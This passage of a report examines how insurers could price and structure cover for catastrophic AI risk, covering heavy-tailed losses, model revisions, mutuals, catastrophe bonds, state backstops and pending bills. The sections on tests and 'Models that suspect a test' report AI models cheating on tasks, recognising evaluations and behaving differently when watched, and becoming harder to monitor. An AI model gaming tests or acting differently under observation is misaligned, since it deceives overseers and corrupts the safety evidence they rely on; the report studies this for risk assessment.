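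A low limit also makes the price more reliable when the exponent is uncertain. The highest figure in the table is less than three times the lowest at a limit of $100 million, but about 31 times the lowest at $10 billion. Lowering the limit did not make the price of the earlier $1 billion policy more accurate, because the uncertainty was about how often claims would occur, not their size.

A developer cannot pay more than it is worth, so no real loss is infinite. The expected loss then depends on the developer's wealth, much as it otherwise depends on the limit.

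Liability losses may well be close to the dangerous range. The 300 casualty catastrophes on Towers Watson's list averaged about $1.8 billion. If the smallest was $100 million, a Pareto distribution with that average has an exponent of about 1.06. An exponent of 1.03, a difference no insurer could detect, would raise the average to $3.4 billion. If the true exponent were 1, even an insurer that had observed 20 AI disasters could typically place it only between about 0.6 and 1.4.

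### Risks that change during the policy

A model of AI risk can go out of date during a one-year policy, whereas a hurricane model built in January is still good in December. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the yearly rate of disasters grew in proportion, the average rate over the policy year would be 3.4 times the rate on the first day. Nobody has shown that risk grows in this way, and better safeguards could offset some of the growth. But an insurer that prices the whole year on the first day's test results is assuming that any growth in risk will be fully offset.

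Trout and colleagues report that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025. Wider use of AI would account for some of this increase, because more users create more chances for an extreme case.

An insurer could cover only named versions of a model, or set a new price whenever the developer releases a new version. This would keep the price closer to the risk, but the developer would no longer know in advance what a year of cover would cost, or whether it could insure its next model.

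Tests can go out of date even faster than policies. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models did. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher writing as peralice (2026), reported that models had kept cheating on a task even when told that it was a test. That finding held for four days, until Anthropic released a model that mostly did not cheat when told.

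Developers see such changes first. Trout acknowledges that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry, not with insurers or governments. Suppose four developers each have a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim and a fifth has a 3% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart would estimate an average expected loss of $10 million per developer. If it charges each that amount plus a load, the four safer developers may decline, leaving the insurer with only the fifth, whose expected loss is $30 million.

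Trout replies that when insurers cannot measure a company's technical risk, they can require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, and base prices on the size of the business and the sectors it serves. These measures would help exclude careless developers but would do less to distinguish between developers that all meet the requirements.

Developers also have limited knowledge of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. These uncertainties would remain even if a developer told an insurer everything it knew.

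### Models that suspect a test

Unlike wind in a laboratory, AI models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

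The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a closer measure, from Anthropic's audits of the same model. In 43% of transcripts, signals inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much, and an insurer would need both estimates.

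The peralice experiment shows what is at stake for a discount. The researcher gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task measured their behaviour:

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

If premiums were proportional to cheating, an insurer using the second row would give the newer model more than twice the discount that the first row supports. The work covered one environment and took a couple of days, and the researcher calls it very tentative. Cheating on a coding task is also very different from causing a disaster.

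Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, used OpenAI's data to compare six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is evidence against correcting test results by assuming that every model does worse in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

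An insurer therefore cannot apply one standard surcharge for test awareness. It would need to know how much each model's behaviour differs between tests and real use, which OpenAI has only begun to track. This difference is also easier to measure for everyday decisions than for catastrophic ones, which rarely come up in real use.

### The 2011 hurricane revision

Even a mature model can change abruptly. In 2011 RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model, based on new research and billions of dollars of claims data. The main change concerned how long storms keep their strength over land. According to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS cat model revision ignites a windstorm* (2011), modelled losses for the portfolios that RMS analysed rose by 20% to 100%.

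A catastrophe model can estimate losses for a whole market fairly accurately and still be badly wrong about individual customers. Artemis' *RMS U.S. hurricane model approved for use in Florida* reports that the revised model raised losses for the whole state by only 6.5%, with lower estimates for some coastal areas such as Miami-Dade and higher ones inland. But many insurers that specialised in inland homes saw their exposure rise by 50% to 70%, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Approves Use of Revised RMS Hurricane Model* (2011), and expected losses on some catastrophe bonds doubled.

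A slide from Liberty Mutual Reinsurance (2012) shows how different the same revision to an exceedance probability curve can sound when it is stated as a change in loss size or as a change in probability. In its example, the 1-in-100 loss rose by 50%, while the loss that used to be 1-in-100 became 150% more likely, or 1 in 40. An insurer with just enough capital for the old 1-in-100 loss would have to expect to run out more than twice as often as it had thought.

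Prices rose less than modelled losses did. An executive at Munich Re's American business said that rates for large US property renewals rose by more than 10% in June and July 2011, and that the new RMS model was a significant reason. Higher catastrophe losses and lower investment income also contributed. By the January 2012 renewals, the model's effect was smaller than many had expected, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 impact on Jan. 1 renewal rates* (2012). When RMS argued in PropertyCasualty360's *Why RMS revised its hurricane model* (2011) that models do not set insurance rates, it was formally correct, but reinsurers were already using the new version to set theirs.

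A model of AI disasters would be based on a few years of incidents and tests, whereas hurricane modellers had more than a century of storm data. A single new finding could therefore change the AI model's results by much more than 100%. Developers might then be unable to afford cover at their next renewal, even though their own systems had not changed.

### One model for every insurer

When many companies use the same model, a revision or an undiscovered error affects them all at once. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) cites surveys of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda. The share that relied on a single vendor's catastrophe model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, and 41% used only RMS. The share using three vendors' models fell from 21% to zero over the same period. European rules that require certified models have encouraged this concentration,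 because certification is expensive and many insurers prefer buying a model to building one.

Heinrich and colleagues simulated a market of insurers, reinsurers and investors that faced random catastrophes, and varied how many risk models the companies used. With too few models, more insurers defaulted and the industry made less profit. This happens because each model underestimates different risks, so insurers that all use the same model sell too much of the same underpriced cover and fail together. If they use several models, an error ruins only some of them, and the others can still pay claims. Reinsurance reduced the problem in the simulation but did not remove it.

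The result comes from a simplified market, and the best available model might be so much better than its competitors that everyone should use it. But the Working Party's comparison with the 2008 financial crisis is a reason for caution about relying on one model. Rating agencies had established a standard approach to valuing mortgage securities, so when its assumptions about house prices proved wrong, almost everyone's valuations were wrong too.

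The wide disagreement among the three cyber models is partly reassuring, because the models are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction and by the same amount. Models of AI risk may be less diverse than they look, because competing vendors would probably rely on the same few developers' published tests and incident reports. Some might also follow Murray and colleagues in using a language model to simulate experts, and different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

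### Charging for ambiguity

Insurers usually charge more when they do not know the probability of a loss, which economists call ambiguity. In *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes* (1995), Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked underwriters to price hypothetical risks, such as earthquake damage, given more or less information. When both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain, the underwriters wanted premiums roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times those for a well-understood risk.

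A later experiment by Cabantous, Hilton, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2011) separated two sources of ambiguity: experts who agreed on a range of probabilities, and experts who each gave a precise figure but disagreed with one another. Insurers tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes when the experts disagreed, but less for house fires. Forecasts of AI disasters resemble the second case, since experts often disagree by orders of magnitude. But the insurers were answering a questionnaire, and in a real market a competitor might have offered a lower price.

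Simon Dietz and Oliver Walker gave a financial reason for such a surcharge in *Ambiguity and Insurance* (2019). In their theory, an insurer wants to maximise profit but must also keep its chance of ruin acceptably low across a range of estimates, not just its favourite one. An ambiguous policy therefore requires more capital, and the customer pays for it:

Premium = expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital the policy requires

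An insurer with a proportional 1% share of the modelled cyber insurance market would have a 1-in-200 loss of $201 million, $241 million or $456 million, depending on which of the three cyber models it used. Holding enough capital for the highest figure instead of the average of the three takes another $157 million. If investors require an 8% annual return on that extra capital, the insurer has to add about $12.5 million to its yearly premiums, even though its estimate of the average loss has not changed.

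Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of compulsory catastrophe cover for a frontier AI developer might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Cyber premiums are typically 0.05% to 0.5%. The premium for the invented $1 billion policy came to about 5% before expenses when both underwriters' views had equal weight, so the quoted range is not absurd. But outsiders can't tell how much of the quoted premium is expected loss. An 8% premium would imply a full payout every 25 years if half of it were expected loss, but perhaps only one every few centuries if nearly all of it paid for capital and ambiguity.

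### Recognised and unrecognised risks

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, is more hopeful, arguing that insurers generally price "known unknowns" well, meaning risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely, but fail badly with "unknown unknowns" that they never considered. Trout cites cyber catastrophes, nuclear accidents and life insurers' pandemic claims as successes, and the September 11 attacks and the effects of COVID-19 on business interruption and cyber insurance as failures.

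If this is right, insurers could price AI disasters once they took them seriously. But the sorting depends heavily on hindsight. Terrorism was already a known risk in 2001, and Trout notes that earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without much reaction from American insurers. They had not considered an attack as large as the one that year, and the scale of a catastrophe is uncertain even when insurers recognise the risk.

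The cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 are an even harder case for the rule. They fell under policies that named the risk, yet Trout attributes them to a failure to foresee the pandemic. If an analyst can attribute any bad year to an unforeseen cause, no losses can show that the rule is wrong about recognised risks.

Hurricane Andrew is the clearest counterexample, because insurers had always known about hurricanes and at least nine of them still failed.

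The successes are also weaker evidence for the rule than they appear. Cyber and nuclear insurers have not yet faced the worst events they cover, and the nuclear premiums that Trout cites date from after Three Mile Island. Life insurers have paid claims from a real pandemic, so their record is the best evidence for the rule.

One could test a narrower version of the rule by listing in advance which policies name a risk and which are silent about it, and predicting that losses will be largest, relative to the premium charged for that risk, in the silent ones. When insurers recognise a risk, they at least charge something for it, set limits and count their policies, whereas they charge nothing for silent cover. NotPetya and the September 11 attacks fit this prediction. An event that ruined insurers through policies that named and priced it would count against the rule.

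By this standard, AI is currently a recognised risk in some policies but not in others. When a developer's policy names misuse and loss of control, the insurer can cap its loss even if it misjudges their probability. The same insurer may also have sold cyber and professional liability policies to some of the thousands of businesses that use the developer's models, and most such policies do not mention AI.

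## Compulsory insurance, a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and state backing

US law makes nuclear reactor owners buy liability insurance, but frontier AI developers can decide how much to carry. Several researchers want to change this, partly so that victims get paid and partly to give developers a stronger reason to prevent disasters.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm it causes

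Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could owe more in damages than it owns. Such a company has too little reason to prevent the largest losses, because it can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose that a developer has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve that chance and so reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year. How much of this the developer saves depends on its assets:

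| Developer's assets | Developer's expected yearly saving | Worth $30m to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $5m | No |
| $50bn | $25m | No |
| $100bn or more | $50m | Yes |

Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the developer has to insure the full $100 billion and the insurer charges for the actual risk, the safeguard lowers the premium by at least $50 million, whatever the developer's assets. Trout cites studies of pollution liability which found that judgment-proof companies take less care and that insurance requirements can help.

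In 2025 Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most cover any company can buy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it later filed its prospectus, so it could now pay such a claim.

After a $500 billion disaster, a developer's high market value would be of limited help in paying claims, because its share price would fall just when it needed to sell new shares. But a $20 billion insurance policy would pay only 4% of such a claim. The judgment-proof argument is therefore strongest for losses far larger than insurers can cover.

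Trout concludes that other problems matter more for the largest developers. They are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and their safety research also benefits competitors who did not pay for it. If a $40 million research project would reduce the expected liability of each of five developers by $10 million, no developer would fund it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $50 million in expected claims. This is an argument for one specialised insurer, whether or not cover is compulsory.

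The main proposals differ in who pays, who sets the price and what a model has to estimate:

| Design | Who pays | Who sets the price | What a model has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | An insurer, up to the limit | The insurer | Each developer's yearly chance of a large claim |
| Mutual | All member developers | The mutual | Mainly how the members' risks compare |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | The bond market | The chance that a disaster meets the payout conditions |
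| State backstop | Taxpayers, above the private layers | The government | The chance and size of the very largest losses |
| Damages for near misses | The developer or its insurer, before any disaster | Courts | The chance that a near miss becomes a disaster |

### A narrow mandate

Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The insurer could not exclude biological weapons, critical infrastructure failures or widespread failures of AI agents.

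The law would also bar "pure" captives, which insure only their parent company, because no outsider would check the safeguards of a developer insured this way. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft already own captives. If the law let them use these, smaller competitors would have to find cover on their own in a very expensive market.

Instead of compulsory insurance, a government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which would not require estimating how often disasters happen. Theoretical results in economics conflict on which of the two rules encourages more care. Trout objects that an asset requirement would not address overconfidence or underfunded research.

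Trout contrasts the narrow mandate with a broad one that would require many developers and deployers to buy about $100 million of cover and would let insurers write exclusions. Insurers would probably compete for this business, but they would exclude catastrophes and adjust prices as ordinary claims came in. Companies would comply with the law while the largest risks stayed uninsured.

Under the narrow mandate, by contrast, insurers may refuse to sell the cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. The government could then encourage developers to form a mutual, or threaten to set up a joint underwriting association, through which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. Trout expects the association to charge more and invest less in preventing losses.

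Changes to liability law could make pricing easier. In 2024 Trout proposed making developers strictly and exclusively liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap. Victims would not have to prove carelessness and could sue only the developer. Such a rule would settle most of the two invented underwriters' disagreement about liability, but they would still disagree about how often disasters happen, and courts would still have to decide whether a model caused the harm.

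### A mutual owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements rather than expert investigations of what went wrong. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.

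A developers' mutual spreads the loss when one member has an accident, but it doesn't help when a shared flaw causes equal losses at every member. If one of five equal members causes a $10 billion loss, each pays $2 billion, including the one responsible. If a shared flaw causes a $10 billion loss at all five, each pays $10 billion, as it would without the mutual.

A mutual can tolerate a less accurate model than an ordinary insurer can, because it returns any surplus to its members and, if its rules allow, can ask them for more when it has charged too little. It mainly has to divide the cost fairly. If one of five members is three times as risky as each of the others and all pay the same, the safer members each pay 20% of the cost instead of 14% and might want to leave. Comparing developers' risks is easier than estimating how often disasters happen, although AI models that detect when they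 are being tested could distort the comparison.

Trout reports that mutuals have the best record of reducing their members' losses, and that even critics of insurance as a form of regulation accept this. Members know the business and have to pay for one another's mistakes. The nuclear industry's property mutual requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost the job.

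AI developers may be less willing to cooperate than the utilities were. Most utilities of that era did not compete for the same customers, whereas OpenAI would have to let engineers from Anthropic, a competitor, examine its failures. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). A federal statute shields insurers from much of it, although the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

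A mutual could also have a reason to keep safety standards low. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company by what its industry normally does. An insurer that covered the entire industry could reduce its claims by discouraging any member from taking more precautions than the rest. Trout proposes strict liability, under which only preventing harm reduces claims.

A proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) might lead developers to form a mutual on their own. If one developer could not pay for a disaster, the others would owe the rest. For example, if a developer owed $60 billion and could pay only $40 billion, four competitors would owe $5 billion each. Developers would have good reason to watch one another, but a careful developer might have to pay for a reckless one that it could not control.

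### Catastrophe bonds for AI

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds. A separate company would hold the investors' money as collateral, and the developer would pay the investors yearly interest, called a coupon.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of the collateral in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top:

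Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral, which would cover at most 2.5% of a $20 billion claim. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The 2% is an assumption, not the output of a catastrophe model. It implies a total loss once in 50 years, if every disaster used up all the collateral. With such a high coupon, investors would make money unless total losses came more often than once in seven to ten years. They could therefore profit even if the estimated frequency were much too low, but developers might pay far too much. If a total loss happened once in 1,000 years, developers would pay 100 to 140 times the expected loss. By comparison, the World Bank's pandemic bonds cost donors about 1.7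 times the modelled loss.

Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger:

- A court award measures liability accurately but may take years, during which investors cannot get their money back.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows a fast payment but creates basis risk.
- A threshold for the whole industry's losses avoids arguments over which developer was responsible, but it weakens each developer's incentive to be careful.

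They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event would set the money aside and a court ruling would release it. This would ensure the money was available, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

The coupon would also depend on a new index of each developer's safety practices, based on outside audits. At the proposed size, this would be a weak incentive. On $100 million of collateral, the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon is $4 million a year, which is very little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The index could have more influence if customers and regulators also used it.

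An AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of AI companies' shares, so investors could lose on their bonds and their shares at once. Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. They add that weak demand for the bonds might be a sign that the risk is higher than developers assume. But investors might equally stay away because they cannot judge the risk. Trout and colleagues argue that developers know much more than investors do, so someone still has to assess the risk before a bond can be sold. Bonds are also expensive, because every dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

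### State backing and the price of the top layer

Trout and colleagues would combine these sources of money, with the government paying for losses beyond what the private sector can bear. They leave the amounts open, but an invented $50 billion claim shows how the layers could work:

| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $1bn | The developer | $1bn |
| Next $2bn | Insurers and bond investors | $2bn |
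| Next $17bn | The developers' mutual | $17bn |
| Everything above $20bn | The government | $30bn |

The government's expected cost is $30 million a year if such a claim comes once in 1,000 years, and $300 million a year if it comes once in 100 years. If the higher figure is right and the government charges only $30 million, it gives developers a hidden subsidy of $270 million a year. In return for premiums and compliance with security rules, the government could offer insurers benefits such as summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps to build weapons.

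*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. The pool would pay for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, whereas the nuclear industry's pool pays only after a severe accident. Claims data would soon help to price the pool, but taxpayers would bear more of the risk of extreme losses.

Trout (2024) goes further in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposing that the government insure developers directly against disasters that no private insurer could cover. Participation would be compulsory above a certain amount of computing power, and developers would pay a fee for each training run so that they pay in advance for the risk they create. For the risk of human extinction, the fee would work purely as a tax, since nobody would be left to compensate.

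The fee encourages precautions only if it reflects them. Trout notes that the US government once charged reactor owners for its indemnity by multiplying a plant's power output by a fixed rate. That fee gave owners no reason to take more care once they had chosen the plant's size. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same defect.

To estimate the probabilities, Trout proposes a regular survey of experts, including the developers. It would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that can reward respondents before anyone knows the right answer. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose that 40% of experts put the yearly chance of a disaster above 1 in 100, but respondents had typically predicted 25%. The scores are:

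Above 1 in 100: ln(40 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.47

Below 1 in 100: ln(60 ÷ 75) ≈ −0.22

In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without its own answers. The survey could draw out knowledge that developers would otherwise keep to themselves, but honest experts who all share the same mistake would still produce a wrong price.

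In the 2025 article, Trout briefly mentions prediction markets as another way to set the government's premiums, and says they need considerable work. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if a disaster happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the disaster's probability. These estimates are poor for rare events. If the true yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, someone who sells the contract at a fair price has to set aside almost a dollar for a year to earn at most a tenth of a cent. Few people would do this, so the price would probably stay too high. A contract on human extinction would be worthless to its buyer, who would not be alive to collect.

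Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many supporters:

Project's total funding = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

If five developers each give $1 million to a project, the government adds $20 million, for a total of $25 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing. This matching would help fund research that benefits the whole industry, as long as developers do not secretly agree to support one another's projects.

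### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the catastrophe bond proposal, has also suggested punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. As Trout explains it, a developer would pay them for smaller harms that show it was also risking an uninsurable disaster. An insurer could then learn from fairly frequent claims instead of waiting for a catastrophe.

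Suppose a careless practice has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so its expected harm is $100 million a year. Suppose it also leads to one provable near miss every five years. If the developer had to pay $500 million in damages for each near miss, it would pay $100 million a year on average, the same as the expected harm.

The court would have to estimate how likely such a near miss was to become a disaster. If its estimate were ten times too high, the developer would owe $5 billion instead of $500 million. Trout expects such estimates to vary widely between courts, and thinks developers might find it safer to spend on lawyers than on safeguards. The awards might also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. A $500 million award for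 a near miss that caused $5 million of actual harm would be 100 times the compensation.

The mandate Trout proposed in 2024 has a similar aim, because it would cover events that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe. Both versions would require replaying incidents to see how much worse they could have been, which developers have only begun to do.

### Would insurers make developers safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers are unlikely to make AI much safer, because they did little to improve cybersecurity. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a customer had set up its encryption. Competition discouraged closer checks, since customers could choose a less demanding insurer. Most premiums therefore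 depended on a customer's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often saved little.

Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked. Their lawyers sometimes made this worse by keeping investigation findings out of written reports, in case a victim's lawyers obtained them. This reduced insurers' payouts but did not prevent further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI, where experts agree even less about which safeguards work.

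Trout replies that even a crude premium can restrain a developer if it rises with the amount of business. Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain safeguards. A hypothetical product shows the difference. It would earn $20 million a year and cause $30 million of expected harm, of which the developer would pay only a tenth because a large disaster would bankrupt it. A safeguard costing $5 million would reduce the expected harm to $10 million:

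| Insurance | What the developer does | Developer's yearly gain | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launches without the safeguard | $17m | $30m |
| Compulsory, $30m premium regardless of safeguards | Does not launch | $0 | $0 |
| Compulsory, $10m premium, safeguard required | Launches with the safeguard | $5m | $10m |

The crude premium prevents the harm but also blocks a product that would be worthwhile with the safeguard. It also has to be roughly right, because a premium of $3 million instead of $30 million would change nothing. Trout's argument about crude premiums therefore depends on the yearly frequency of disasters, which is the hardest number to estimate. Requiring a safeguard is more promising, because the insurer only has to know that the safeguard works and is worth its cost.

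Trout adds that cyber insurers have improved, and many now scan customers' systems continuously. Trout also cites their healthy loss ratios, which mean that premiums cover claims but don't measure whether customers suffer fewer attacks. Workplace insurance is more relevant evidence of whether insurers reduce harm. After US states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better technology also contributed.

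The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both want developers to report more about their safeguards, and Trout accepts that competing insurers often neglect prevention. They mainly disagree about whether a specialised insurer with billions of dollars at stake would behave differently from the cyber insurers. The nuclear insurers' record suggests that it would inspect its customers much more closely, but those insurers had stable technology to inspect and worked alongside a strong regulator.

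### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make customers less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 0.5%. An uninsured developer that can afford the loss would take the precaution because it saves $15 million a year on average. If the developer is fully insured and its premium ignores precautions, the precaution saves it nothing. If it has to bear 20% of any loss, it saves only $3 million a year. It would have to bear about two thirds of the loss before the precaution became worthwhile.

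Badly priced insurance could therefore make a rich developer less careful than it would be with no insurance. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover that starts only after a developer has used up its own assets. This would largely avoid the problem, because the developer would lose its own money first. But for a company with $131 billion, the policy would start to pay at a level of loss where insurers have neither a credible model nor enough capital.

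### When nobody has a credible price

If insurers can't agree on a price, they may refuse to sell, and a strict mandate could then stop development altogether. Trout considers that too great a sacrifice. A refusal would not prove that the risk was unacceptable, because insurers also refuse risks when they lack data or capital, though some people who fear AI disasters might still see it as a useful warning.

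High premiums could also protect the largest companies from competition. With a premium of 8% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $160 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.3% of it on the premium, while one with $400 million would spend 40%. Trout suggests requiring less cover from smaller developers. This would keep them in business, but a small developer's model might be able to cause an equally large disaster.

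Governments would face pressure to lower premiums. Suppose officials cap the premium for $2 billion of cover at $20 million, and the true yearly chance of a full claim is 3%. The expected loss is $60 million a year, so someone else bears the remaining $40 million of expected loss for each developer. Trout points out that requiring the insurer to keep a high rating would help it resist such pressure. A government programme has no such check, and the US terrorism backstop charges insurers nothing in advance.

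A mutual is less vulnerable to a wrong price because its members pay for any shortfall themselves. They might still set premiums too low if they expected a government rescue. A law could require them to pay more after a disaster, as reactor owners do, without anyone having to estimate how often disasters happen. But this works only if the surviving members can afford to pay, and a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI would weaken all their finances at once.

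### Bills and official proposals

There appears to be no bill or official proposal from 2025 or 2026 that would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, though state legislatures have so many AI bills that one could have been missed. Outside government, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for a requirement modelled on car insurance, whose insurers pay for independent crash tests. But car insurers see so many crashes every year that they can check whether the tests predict claims.

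Recent legislation has dealt with reporting and liability instead. California's S.B. 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the law caps the penalty for a major incident at $1 million, even if more than 50 people die or damage exceeds $1 billion.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including events that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Its summary mentions no insurance requirement. An Illinois bill from February 2026 uses almost the same thresholds but would protect developers from civil liability, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Depending on which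 bill applied, a developer could owe all of the damages from a disaster or little or nothing, so an insurer could not set a premium from even a perfect forecast of AI disasters alone.
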